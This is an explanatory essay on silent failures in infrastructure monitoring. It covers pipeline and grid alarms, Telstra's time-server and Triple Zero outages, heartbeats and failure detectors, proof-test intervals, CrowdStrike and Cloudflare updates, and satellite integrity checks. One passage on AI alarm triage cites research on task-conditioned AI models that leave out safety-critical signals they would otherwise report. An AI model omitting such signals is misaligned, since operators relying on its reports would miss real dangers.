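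Requiring a stated reason for dismissing an alarm would not have been enough at Enbridge, where staff had a reason and repeated it for 17 hours. Bainbridge observed that people can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are, and staff could fill in a "reason" box just as automatically. The requirement would be more useful if the reason had to include a prediction and a deadline, such as "pressure will return within ten minutes", with a shutdown if the prediction failed. Enbridge already had a similar ten-minute rule, but staff had become used to exceeding it. Someone outside the discussion would therefore need to enforce the deadline, or software could do so where an automatic shutdown is safe. This proposal is based on the accident and has little experimental evidence behind it. The NTSB itself recommended training control-room staff as teams twice a year.

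### Would AI triage solve the problem?

An AI that sorted alarms before anyone saw them could greatly reduce overload. Its performance would not drop overnight, and it could check each alarm against the terrain, pumping volumes and emergency calls. Suppose it receives 10,000 alarms, of which 200 are genuine, and passes on 99% of the genuine ones and discards 99% of the rest. Staff would then see 296 alarms, two thirds of them genuine.

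However, two genuine alarms would be among the 9,704 it discarded. A person who checked a random 100 of those would have about a 2% chance of seeing either. Because the AI would nearly always be right, this is the kind of supervision that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a specific task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report, and predicts that over-trusting users will not notice. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) adds that oversight is limited by the reviewer's capacity at the time, and criticises systems that send work to people as if they never tired. It proposes measuring operators' workload and routing decisions accordingly.

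AI triage could also repeat past misjudgements. At Enbridge, an analyst already decided whether leak alarms were valid, and everyone else deferred to that analyst. An AI trained on such decisions could learn to attribute leak alarms during a shutdown to column separation. A safer design would let the AI group and rank alarms and attach evidence to them, but not close the few that could signal a disaster. For Line 6B, the most useful evidence would have been the difference between the amount of oil going in and the amount coming out.

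## Treating silence as a possible alarm

At Enbridge, a manager took the lack of phone calls as a sign that the pipeline was intact. Seven years earlier, operators at an Ohio power company had drawn a similar conclusion from a lack of alarms, shortly before a blackout that affected about 55 million people in the United States and Canada.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The company, FirstEnergy, ran its part of the grid with conventional control-room software. A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to warn it of wider dangers. MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to estimate voltages and power flows. Another program uses that estimate to calculate whether the grid could survive losing one more line. FirstEnergy's alarms and MISO's estimator both stopped working that afternoon. The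 times below come from *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. A line "trips" when its protective equipment disconnects it.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's estimator gives an unusable result because it has the wrong status for one line. An analyst switches off its automatic five-minute runs, fixes the problem by 1:07, forgets to switch the runs back on and goes to lunch. |
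| 1:31 | A large generator near Cleveland shuts down. |
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm. |
| 2:32 | A neighbouring company, AEP, calls about a brief trip on a shared line. FirstEnergy has no alarm for it. |
| 2:40 | MISO finds that its estimator is not running automatically. Once restarted, it fails again because of another line with the wrong status. |
| 2:41 and 2:54 | FirstEnergy's main alarm server fails, then its backup. |
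| 3:05 | The first of three major FirstEnergy lines touches a tree and trips. |
| 3:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen. |
| 3:32 and 3:41 | The second and third lines trip, also after touching trees. |
| 3:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the screens do not seem to be updating. |
| 4:04 | MISO's tools are fully back in automatic operation. |
| 4:06 | A fourth major line trips from overload, and the blackout spreads out of Ohio. |

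FirstEnergy's alarm program had stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system still collected accurate measurements and sent them to MISO and AEP. The operators could have followed the state of the grid by checking their screens one at a time, but they saw no reason to, because the system didn't warn them that its alarms had failed. When AEP called again at 3:19 to confirm the earlier trip, FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. AEP then dismissed its own correct evidence as a "fluke". Some of FirstEnergy's paper charts kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last value, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had noticed.

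Automatic pages had alerted the computer staff to both server failures, but the staff did not tell the control room. After the restart at 3:08, the start-up checks showed every expected process running, and the staff considered the job done without asking the operators whether alarms were arriving.

The alarm failure went unrecognised for 88 minutes, but it was not the only cause of the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped would have prevented the wider collapse. FirstEnergy did not do this even in the 24 minutes after an operator recognised the computer problem. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American power grids, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation, and its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the causes to people's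 decisions and failures to act. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the governments' report mostly blamed FirstEnergy for poor communication, inadequate training and untrimmed trees.

According to Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*, a FirstEnergy spokesman said the software defect had never appeared before that day and took weeks to find. But staff told the investigators that the alarm program had failed before in other ways, so the company already had reason to plan for losing its alarms.

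### Telstra's emergency calls in May 2018

Telstra could no longer monitor one transmission device, although the rest of its alarm system kept working. At 3:46 a.m. on 3 May 2018, an alarm showed that a controller card had failed in the device, which was at an exchange in Victoria. The system already showed about 26,000 alarms, 13,000 of them rated critical, and Telstra considered that number typical. The failure had also disconnected the device from the monitoring system, so any further fault in it would raise no alarm, according to iTnews' *Telstra overlooked card failure that led to Triple Zero outage*.

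Early on 4 May, a fire damaged an important cable near Orange in New South Wales. The damage, the failed card and a software fault together disrupted Triple Zero calls in several parts of the country. Telstra recognised the card's importance at 7:30 a.m., almost 28 hours after the alarm, and fully restored the service around midday. Only 5,148 of 12,224 calls reached an operator, though some of the other callers hung up. The Northern Daily Leader's *1400 Triple Zero calls weren't connected during Telstra's May outage* gives two lower official counts of unconnected calls, just over 1,400 and 3,912, which seem to use different definitions.

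FirstEnergy's alarms all stopped, while at Telstra thousands of other alarms made it hard to notice that one device had stopped reporting. An alarm that means "this device can no longer report" should therefore rank at least as high as the worst alarm the device could have sent. Telstra has since added software that combines several minor alarms into a critical one. This can reveal a fault through its effects on neighbouring equipment, but to catch a device that has stopped reporting, the software would also have to count a missing report as a symptom.

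### Heartbeats, watchdog timers and dead man's switches

Silence is weak evidence of failure when a working system might also have been silent. Suppose a control room normally receives 12 alarms an hour at random times, and that before a quiet spell begins there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the alarm software has stalled. The chance that working software produces no alarms for half an hour is e^(−6), or 0.25%, so after half an hour of silence the chance of a stall is only about 4%. After a full hour it is about 94%. Real alarms tend to come in bursts, which makes quiet hours more common and the conclusion less certain. A signal that arrives at fixed times removes most of this doubt.

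A heartbeat is a signal of this kind. At the invented water company, it would work as follows:

1. Each remote unit sends a short message to the control centre every 10 seconds.
2. The centre keeps a countdown for each unit and restarts it whenever a message arrives.
3. If a countdown reaches zero, the centre raises an alarm for that unit.

A watchdog timer does a similar job inside one machine. A separate circuit counts down from, say, two seconds, and the main program resets it at the end of each cycle of work. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the circuit restarts the machine. If FirstEnergy's alarm program had reset a watchdog only after finishing each event, the timer would have run out soon after the program stalled. An automatic restart would probably not have fixed the problem, because restarting one server at 3:08 did not, so the watchdog would also have had to alert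 a person. FirstEnergy cleared the fault only by shutting down and restarting the whole system the next morning.

A dead man's switch is triggered when its operator stops responding. A train driver has to keep a pedal pressed, and if the driver collapses, the pedal rises and the brakes come on. This works well for trains because stopping is usually safe. An emergency telephone service can't safely stop, so a missing signal has to activate a backup or alert somebody who can make repairs.

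American grid operators now have to watch their alarm software in this way. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* requires an "alarm process monitor" that notifies control-room operators when the alarm software fails. The *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples, and says the monitor must not fail at the same time as the alarms. However, a company can offer a system specification as evidence that it complies, though this shows only what the monitor is meant to do. Deliberately stalling the alarm software at a quiet time would be better evidence.

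The requirement addresses a common problem. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* mentions that companies voluntarily reported 521 events involving control-room systems between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. Few probably resembled the 2003 failure, but the reports show that operators regularly have to work without some of their tools.

### Dead or merely slow?

When a heartbeat is late, the monitor cannot be sure whether the sender has stopped or the message has been delayed. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), developed the standard theory of this problem. They consider a group of programs that communicate only by messages, in which a program may crash and never recover. Each program has a failure detector, which keeps a list of the programs it currently suspects of having crashed, and the list may be wrong.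 The theory judges detectors on two properties:

- Completeness concerns missed crashes. In its strong form, every working program eventually suspects every crashed program, and goes on suspecting it for good.
- Accuracy concerns false suspicions. In its strong form, no program suspects another before it has crashed.

A detector needs to be both complete and accurate. It would be complete if it always suspected everything, but it would also be useless. FirstEnergy's operators in effect relied on a detector with the opposite flaw, which was perfectly accurate only because it never suspected anything.

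If messages can take any length of time, no detector can guarantee both that it will catch every crash and that it will never suspect a working component. Suppose a monitor waits 30 seconds for a pump controller's heartbeat. The controller may have crashed, or it may be working but its message will take 31 seconds. The monitor receives nothing during those 30 seconds in either case, so it has to respond the same way in both. If it suspects the controller, it is wrong if the message is just late. A monitor that waits 60 seconds can make the same mistake with a message that takes 61, and one that waits forever misses the crash.

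Chandra and Toueg therefore settle for eventual accuracy. Their detector starts with a default timeout. If a message arrives from a program it already suspects, it withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for that program by one unit. Suppose the timeout starts at 30 seconds, the unit is one second, and gaps between a working controller's messages never exceed 40 seconds. The monitor can then make at most ten mistakes about that controller, because after ten it waits the full 40 seconds. Nobody has to know the 40-second limit in advance, but a limit has to exist. The drawback for infrastructure is that the timeout never gets shorter, so a deteriorating radio link would gradually make the monitor wait through longer silences before it suspects a failure.

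How long to wait also depends on how much harm a false suspicion can do. In the algorithms that Chandra and Toueg built on such detectors, a false suspicion can delay the group's work but cannot make its members reach conflicting decisions. They contrast this with Isis, a software toolkit that forced any suspected program out of the group. Isis needed a long timeout, more than 10 seconds at the time, because removing too many healthy programs could shut down the whole system. A water company could likewise use a short timeout before asking someone to check a pump and a much longer one before switching it off automatically.

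An operator sometimes has less need than a computer to know whether a device is dead or slow. The message "No data from the hillside tank since 2:14" is true whether the remote unit has failed or the link is slow, and either way the operator has no current data on the tank. Screens can show when data has stopped updating. NERC lists readings that have not changed within a set time among the data problems that grid companies may need to flag, for example with a colour code. Such a flag could have drawn attention to FirstEnergy's unchanging charts.

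### Choosing a timeout

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2002), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, proposed measuring how fast a detector notices real failures and how well it avoids false alarms. Improving one usually worsens the other. Suppose each of the water company's 400 remote units sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the radio network loses 1% of messages at random, and the centre raises an alarm after k messages in a row fail to arrive. A working unit sends 8,640 messages a day, so runs of at least k lost messages cause about 8,640 × 0.99 × 0.01^k false alarms per unit per day.

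| Missed messages before an alarm | Average time to detect a dead unit | False alarms from all 400 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 34,000 a day |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 340 a day |
| 3 | 25 seconds | 3 or 4 a day |
| 4 | 35 seconds | one a month |

Waiting for a fourth missed message delays the alarm by ten seconds and removes nearly all the remaining false alarms. The delay is worthwhile for a water tank, which takes hours to empty, but a power grid may need some responses within milliseconds. The table also underestimates false alarms, because radio messages are often lost in clusters. A one-minute burst of storm interference would block six in a row and set off an alarm at any of these settings.

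Some software adjusts the timeout to the network. *Failure Detector Configuration*, a manual for Hazelcast, a system for sharing data between servers, describes a detector that calculates a suspicion score φ. In the usual form of this method, φ = −log₁₀(P), where P is the chance that a working machine would be silent for this long, judging by its recent messages. The administrator still has to choose the threshold at which the detector treats a machine as failed. A threshold of 1 accepts about a 10% chance of mistaking a working machine for a failed one, and a threshold of 2 about 1%.

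### What a heartbeat misses

A system can keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped doing its work, as happened in the Azure incidents. Similarly, FirstEnergy's start-up checks confirmed that the alarm program was running but not that it could raise an alarm. A stuck sensor that sends a reading of 3.2 metres every few seconds would also pass a heartbeat check.

An end-to-end test checks whether a system does its job. FirstEnergy could have added an imaginary switch to its system, changed the switch's position every five minutes, and used a separate computer to check that an alarm reached the operators' screens. The first missing test alarm would have revealed the stall by about 2:20 p.m., 45 minutes before the first major line tripped. The test would also have failed after the 3:08 restart, when the computer staff thought they had repaired the server. Knowing earlier might not have prevented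 the blackout, given what the operators did after 3:42, but it would have given them much more time to check their screens manually and take AEP's calls seriously.

At MISO, a monitor could have checked whether the estimator was producing a solution every five minutes, as it was supposed to, instead of whether the program was running. An alarm after two missed solutions would have sounded soon after 1 p.m., and the analyst could have switched the automatic runs back on. The estimator would then have begun to fail shortly after 2:02, when the second problem line tripped, instead of at 2:40. If the diagnosis had still taken an hour, MISO would have had a working estimate a little after 3 p.m., about when FirstEnergy lost its first major line.

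End-to-end tests have limits too. A test message may pass through a part of the program that still works, and operators who see many tests may dismiss a real alarm as another test.

### Proof tests for equipment that rarely acts

Some safety equipment rarely has to act. A valve that shuts off the chlorine supply if a dosing pump runs out of control may stand open for years. It could rust in place unnoticed while its controller kept sending a normal heartbeat. The only way to find out whether the valve still closes is to close it. Engineers call this a proof test, a periodic trial of a safety function to find failures that nothing else would reveal.

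The main question is how often to test. Let T be the time between tests, and let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures, which would stop the valve from closing and go unnoticed until the next test. If the valve was working at the last test, the chance that it has failed by time t after that test is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. This chance rises steadily from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, so its average is about λT/2. This is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the valve does not close when an emergency arises at a random moment.

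With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the valve fails on average once in 57 years. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and the average probability that the valve is stuck is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088, which is roughly one emergency in 114. Monthly tests divide this probability by 12, to about 0.00073, or one in 1,370.

Very frequent tests can do more harm than good, however. Suppose each test takes the protection out of action for two hours while chlorine dosing continues. This adds 2/T to the probability:

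| Test interval | λT/2 | Including two hours out of action per test |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0088 | 0.0090 |
| Three months | 0.0022 | 0.0031 |
| Two months | 0.0015 | 0.0028 |
| One month | 0.0007 | 0.0035 |
| One week | 0.0002 | 0.0121 |

The best test interval here is about two months, and testing weekly is worse than testing yearly. The company can avoid this problem by stopping the dosing during the test. Each test also creates a risk that someone will leave something switched off, as MISO's analyst did.

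The formula rests on several assumptions:

- There is one channel, meaning one sensor, one controller and one valve, with no backup. (A second channel helps, but less than multiplying the probabilities suggests if both can fail for the same reason.)
- The failure rate is known and constant, and λT is small.
- The test finds every dangerous failure, and the repair leaves the equipment as good as new.
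- Testing and repair take almost no time.
- Emergencies are no more likely when the equipment has failed than when it is working.

The assumption that a test finds every dangerous failure matters a great deal. If the tests detect only 90% of these failures, and the other 10% stay hidden until the company replaces the valve after ten years, the average probability with yearly tests is 0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.0876, or about 0.017. With monthly tests it is still about 0.009. Testing 12 times as often therefore cuts the risk by less than half, and a more thorough test would reduce it more than a more frequent one.

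### Which assumptions AI breaks

Suppose the water company gives the decision to an AI model, which reads the sensors and closes a valve when it recognises a burst main. The formula still works for the valve and for random breakdowns of the computer, but it fits the model badly. The argument for this below is based on the formula's assumptions, because there is little evidence on such systems in service.

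A trained model's mistakes depend on its inputs, and their frequency can change overnight if a provider alters a setting, or slowly through drift. A model therefore does not fail at a steady rate, and neither does conventional software. FirstEnergy's alarm program contained its defect before 14 August, but would almost certainly have passed a test on 13 August.

Tests of a model are also far from complete, because a fixed set of questions covers a tiny share of the inputs the model could receive. Retraining that corrects one kind of mistake can introduce another, so a repair does not reliably leave the model as good as new.

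The most dangerous difference is that emergencies can make model errors more likely. Suppose the model misses 0.5% of ordinary bursts in tests. In an earthquake, many mains burst at once and some sensors lose power, so the data are unlike anything in its training, and it misses 60% of the bursts. If one emergency in 20 is of this kind, the model's overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 3.5%, which is seven times the rate in tests.

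The company could instead estimate the chance of failure directly by testing the model on many realistic emergencies. If the model handles n independent cases without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure probability is below about 3/n. Matching the valve's 0.0088 would take about 340 cases, and matching 0.00073 would take about 4,100. The cases would have to include earthquakes and broken sensors in realistic proportions, and few utilities have records of that many emergencies. Every update to the model would also require new trials, and a company that rents its model may not know when it is updated.

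## When the component that distributes data or updates is the one failing

A time server that gives out the wrong date can still send its heartbeats on schedule and answer every request. On 8 July 2026 a server in Melbourne restarted with a date in November 2006, and by breakfast time the error had disrupted Telstra's mobile network across Australia. The equipment was conventional. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), which Telstra commissioned, traces the outage to changes that engineers made in 2020.

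### How Telstra's clocks depended on one another

A computer's clock counts the ticks of a quartz crystal. The crystal drifts, so the computer regularly corrects its clock over the network using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). NTP ranks time sources by their distance from a reference. An atomic clock or GPS receiver is stratum 0, a server attached to it is stratum 1, a server that takes its time from that one is stratum 2, and so on. A computer with several sources chooses mainly by how well they agree and how precise they are, but it also prefers lower stratum numbers. Each stratum 1 server therefore affects the clocks of all the machines below it, whether its own time is right or wrong, according to an article by two timing researchers republished by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS).

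Technology Audit Partners judged that Telstra's 2010 design for distributing time to its mobile core was sound. Three stratum 1 sources at the National Measurement Institute supplied the time to two stratum 2 servers, in Sydney and Melbourne. Those two supplied it to three stratum 3 servers, in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, which passed it to the equipment that handles calls and data. Servers took the time from the level above and exchanged it only with others on their own level.

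In 2020 Telstra replaced ageing time-server hardware. In the new chassis, a stratum 2 server could not supply a stratum 3 server in the same housing. This left the stratum 3 servers in Melbourne and Sydney with only one proper source each, located in the other city. Engineers also changed the servers to "peering", which let them take time from any server they could find, including those lower in the hierarchy. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked into the risk. The new chassis contained a GPS card as a spare source, but it would take over only if somebody configured it by hand.

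By October 2025 the Melbourne stratum 3 server was losing its link to Sydney several times a day. An incident report recorded that it had dropped to stratum 5 because it was taking its time from a stratum 4 machine, which ranked below its own usual level. The staff working on the problem did not recognise what this meant. They activated the GPS card, which raised the server to stratum 1, level with the National Measurement Institute. Its clients became stratum 2, the same rank as the servers that were supposed to supply the whole network. Nobody documented the change properly or opened a ticket to find out why the link kept failing.

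Vicki Brady, Telstra's chief executive, told reporters she would not call the 2020 design broken, only different, according to iTnews' *Telstra sowed seeds for its July mobile outage in 2020* (2026). She blamed poor documentation and a lack of overall ownership. But two of the three stratum 3 servers had lost their second source, and better documentation would not have restored it.

### Why the GPS card gave a date in 2006

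GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number from 0 to 1,023. The number returns to zero about every 19.6 years, most recently in April 2019, so the receiver has to add the right multiple of 1,024 to get the full date. In the week of the outage the satellites were broadcasting week 378, and the correct count was 378 + 2 × 1,024 = 2,426 weeks after January 1980, which is July 2026. After its restart, the Melbourne card in effect added 1,024 only once and got 1,402 weeks, which is November 2006.

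A receiver that passed safely through the official rollover in April 2019 can still make this mistake years later, because many receivers have a rollover date of their own. SEL (2019), which makes equipment for power grids, warned customers that some of its clocks would roll over in September 2024 and other devices as early as February 2027. In *S200 / S250 / S300 syncservers will experience GPS rollover*, Sommars (2022) passed on a similar warning that other time servers from Telstra's supplier would roll over on 18 September 2022.

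The mistake also leaves the time of day correct. Cisco describes modems with a similar fault that show the right time but a date off by 7,168 days. That is exactly 1,024 weeks, so the day of the week is right too. A monitor that compared only minutes and seconds would have found nothing wrong in Melbourne.

The supplier had been issuing warnings since 2020. Telstra logged the problem in September 2022, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million-user outage*, but decided the update was unnecessary because nothing relied on the GPS card. That decision was defensible until October 2025, when the card became the Melbourne server's main source. A reminder arrived in January 2026, but the staff who assessed it were working from records that did not show the change.

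### How a majority agreed on the wrong date

Having several time sources is supposed to protect against one bad clock. This protection fails if there is a timing loop, in which sources appear independent but confirm one another. A loop could form in a hypothetical network where a client gets the time from servers A, B and C, and B and C normally get theirs from a fourth server, D.

1. A restarts with a date in 2006. B and C still have 2026, so the client ignores A.
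2. D is off for maintenance. B looks for another source and picks A, because A is listed as stratum 1. B now has 2006.
3. The client finds two of its three sources in agreement on 2006 and changes its own date.
4. C looks for a new source too. Because peering lets it consult machines below it, it compares A, B and the client, finds that all three agree, and changes to 2006.

By the end there are four matching dates, all from one GPS card. Something similar happened at Telstra on a larger scale. Once most of the available sources agreed on 2006, the equipment that depended on them accepted the date. The work in Melbourne had also switched off the stratum 2 server in the same chassis, removing a correct source when it was most needed. The published findings do not explain why Sydney's stratum 2 server, which had its own time feed from the National Measurement Institute in the original design,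 did not keep the correct date.

An engineer can find out how many independent sources a client has by tracing each source to its reference clock and counting the different clocks. The client in the example had three sources but only one reference clock. Technology Audit Partners say at least two independent reference clocks are critical. They also warn that redundancy alone does not protect services that run across a whole network, such as time, address lookup and routing. Telstra had redundancy of this kind, with time servers in three cities.

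### Ninety minutes without a visible alarm

| Time on 8 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:50 a.m. | The Melbourne server comes back on line and begins sending out the wrong date. |
| About 4:00 a.m. | Equipment that registers phones on the network begins to reset, and customers lose service. |
| 4:20 a.m. | Telstra's staff see a flood of timing alarms. |
| 4:29 a.m. | Customers' web searches about Telstra outages pass an alarm threshold. |
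| 4:47 a.m. | The full major-incident process is under way. |
| 7:11 a.m. | Telstra isolates the Melbourne server. |
| 12:12 p.m. | Most customers on monthly contracts have service again. |

(Telstra told a Senate committee in July that the disruption began at 3:38 a.m. The investigators' later figure of 2:50 comes from a fuller examination and is probably the better one.)

The wrong date caused failures partly because security certificates are valid only between two dates. iTnews' *Telstra broke its network with undocumented time fix* explains that a machine set to 2006 can refuse a secure connection because a certificate issued in 2025 is not valid yet. At its peak, the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions. TelSoc reports that 604 emergency calls failed, although 172 of those callers then connected through another company's network. The investigation found eight more failed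 calls, according to Michael West Media's *Lack of oversight, expertise drove major Telstra outage* (2026).

The time service's failure at 2:50 was itself silent, because nobody responsible knew about it for 90 minutes. The telephone service failed about 70 minutes after the time service, which left a useful warning period that Telstra missed for several reasons. Alarms from the time servers did not appear in the standard monitoring tools, and a few people checked them in a separate system during business hours. Telstra had put the replacement work in its highest risk category, but the procedure did not include checking that the restarted server had the right date. Alarms from the equipment that used the time lacked the severity or detail to prompt quick action.

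Finding the source took almost three hours after the first visible alarms. Support staff could find no record of that night's work and no details or contacts for the servers. The two main NTP engineers on the job had gone on a mandatory rest break. Telstra's first test calls to Triple Zero succeeded, which is unsurprising because more than half of all calls were getting through.

Isolating the server did not undo the damage, because other equipment had already stored the wrong date. Corrupted records for about 30,000 ranges of network addresses blocked users even when the network had room for them. Telstra fixed the last problems on 11 July. It has since moved to newer time servers and added monitoring and alarms, according to Telstra's *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*.

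### CrowdStrike's update and Cloudflare's model file

The security company CrowdStrike sends its customers' computers frequent updates on new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, including many at airlines, banks and health services, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definition file listed 21 input values for one kind of rule, while the program on each computer supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February but did no harm at first, because every earlier rule and all 12 of the company's automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. The July update included a rule that required a specific value there, so the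 program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike checked the rule before sending it, but its validator used the definition file, so it also expected 21 values and passed the rule. As with Telstra's clocks, the check matched the thing it checked because both had the same source.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Machines that had already crashed often needed on-site repair, and the number of machines online took ten days to return to about 99% of its usual level.

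The update contained no AI. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company shipped its AI models with full software releases, which it tested internally and then with early adopters. Customers could stay one or two versions behind on these releases. CrowdStrike treated the faulty rule as configuration data, which it sent to every connected machine at once and did not let customers delay.

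Cloudflare also released software in stages but some data files instantly. One of these files lists the traits, or features, that Cloudflare's bot-detection model uses. Cloudflare sends out a new version every few minutes because attackers change tactics quickly. During the November 2025 outage, the file contained more than 200 features instead of the usual 60 or so (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its proxy, the software that handles their traffic, and the two versions reacted differently to the file.

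The new proxy crashed and returned error messages. An automated test detected this within about three minutes of the first errors. The old proxy returned no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people, while sites that ignored it were unaffected. Prince does not say separately when staff discovered the zero scores. If every customer had still been on the old proxy, errors would not have spiked, and complaints from blocked visitors might have been the first sign of the failure.

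Even the visible part of the failure was confusing, because only some of the database servers that generated the file had received the change that caused the fault. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack. They took about two hours to identify the file as the trigger and nearly another hour to replace it everywhere.

### What receivers can do for themselves

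A machine that receives data can reject impossible values. A program built in 2025 cannot be running in 2006, so it can reject any date earlier than its build date without consulting another clock. Similarly, the widely used time program ntpd shuts down by default if it would have to change the clock by more than 1,000 seconds, although many systems allow one larger jump at start-up. Technology Audit Partners say that the wrong date did not affect all of Telstra's equipment, and limits like these may be one reason.

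The receiver also needs a safe way to respond when a value breaks the limit. Cloudflare's new proxy crashed when a file exceeded its limit of 200 features. Cloudflare says that since its work in spring 2026, a proxy that cannot read a new file keeps the old one, or lets traffic through without a score if there is no old file. How long an old version stays usable depends on the data. A bot-detection file from five minutes earlier is nearly as good as a new one, but a tank level from five hours earlier is not. An ordinary quartz clock might drift by a second a day, so Telstra's equipment could have rejected the new date and kept checking certificates for weeks using its own clock. Equipment that needs timing accurate to a millionth of a second could have relied on its own clock for a much shorter time.

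A staged release sends an update to a small group first, then to larger groups after the results are checked, and stops automatically if something goes wrong. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare adopted this method for configuration data after their outages. It works best for faults that affect every machine at once. If the water company sends an update to four of its 400 remote units and the update disables all four, the other 396 are safe. But if the fault affects only one unit in 200, the chance that it shows up in a group of four is 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2%. In a group of 40 it is 18%. Microsoft's gateway defect went undetected during a gradual release in 2026 because it occurred only on powerful servers under heavy traffic.

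The halt also has to depend on the right measurement. Cloudflare says its new system would stop a repeat of the November change at an early stage. This is convincing for the proxy that returned errors. To catch the old proxy's behaviour, the system would have to monitor the scores, for example by halting if the share of visitors with a score of zero suddenly rose.

Gradual release without an automatic halt can still do a lot of damage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up program that began deleting customers' internet address ranges by mistake. The program was part of Cloudflare's work on making changes safer. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it, or about 22 a minute. At that rate, a rule that paused the program after 50 withdrawals would have stopped it in a little over two minutes. Cloudflare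 planned to add a circuit breaker of this kind.

Operators cannot roll out a new date to their machines in stages, because machines with different dates may reject each other's connections. But they can keep a restarted server out of service until its date matches that of a clock that does not get its time from that server. *Network Time Protocol BCP* (Reilly, 2019), a guide to good practice, separately recommends using enough time sources and using different kinds of reference clock. Telstra's outage shows why operators have to follow both recommendations.

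### How satellite navigation warns of its own errors

Aviation has precise rules for when to stop trusting a system that distributes data, such as GPS. A satellite with a faulty clock can put an aircraft's calculated position off by hundreds of metres while the cockpit display looks normal. Engineers call a navigation system's ability to warn of such errors in time its integrity. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets an alert limit (the largest position error allowed without a warning), a time-to-alert (how long the system may take to warn the crew once the error exceeds that limit) and a maximum probability that a dangerous error goes unreported.

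| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Time-to-alert | Allowed chance of an unreported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising over land | 3.7 km | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

The limits become stricter near the ground because the pilot has less room and less time to correct an error.

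The first two rows determine what share of faults the receiver may miss. Designers have traditionally assumed that a satellite in view develops a serious fault about once in 10,000 hours. If the receiver misses no more than one such fault in 1,000 (the allowed probability of missed detection), the chance of an unreported fault is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets the limit.

The receiver finds faults by comparing satellites. It needs four to calculate its position and the exact time. With five in view, it can calculate five positions, leaving out a different satellite each time. If all the satellites are correct, the five positions nearly coincide. If one is faulty, they scatter, and the crew gets a warning. The receiver cannot identify the faulty satellite with only five in view, because any four signals produce an answer that fits them. With six, it can leave out one at a time and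 check whether the other five agree. Only the group without the faulty satellite will agree, so the receiver can exclude that satellite and continue navigating.

Sometimes the satellites are so badly placed that this comparison could miss a dangerous error. The receiver calculates the largest error its checks might miss, and if that exceeds the alert limit, it warns the crew even though nothing may be wrong. Few infrastructure monitors do anything comparable. Telstra's standard monitoring tools could not detect the time servers' alarms, and nothing on the screens showed staff that these alarms were not covered.

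Comparing satellites works only if few of them are wrong at once. If the ground controllers sent the same bad data to many satellites, their signals could be consistent with each other and still give a wrong position, just as Telstra's clocks all showed the same wrong date. Aviation therefore has a separate check. Ground stations at precisely known positions measure the satellites' signals and compare them with the signals expected there. If a signal is wrong, another satellite broadcasts an instruction not to use it, within about six seconds for a precision approach. In the United States, the aviation regulator runs this network while the military runs GPS, so the check does not depend on the distributor. If the warning messages stop arriving, the receiver stops using that service within seconds.

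None of this would have detected the fault in Melbourne, because the satellites were sending the correct week number and the card misread it. Telstra could have applied the same method to its own time servers. If it had compared each server with an independent clock every ten seconds, with an alert limit of one second and a time-to-alert of one minute, staff would have been warned by 2:51 a.m., more than an hour before customers lost service.

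### Centrally updated AI models

How a company classifies an AI model determines whether it releases the model slowly, in stages, or sends it out quickly to everyone. CrowdStrike released its models in stages. But a model's learned values, instructions and settings are all data, which a company may send out quickly, as Cloudflare did with its model's list of features. An operator that buys AI could reasonably ask its supplier which of these parts it releases in stages and which it sends to every customer at once.

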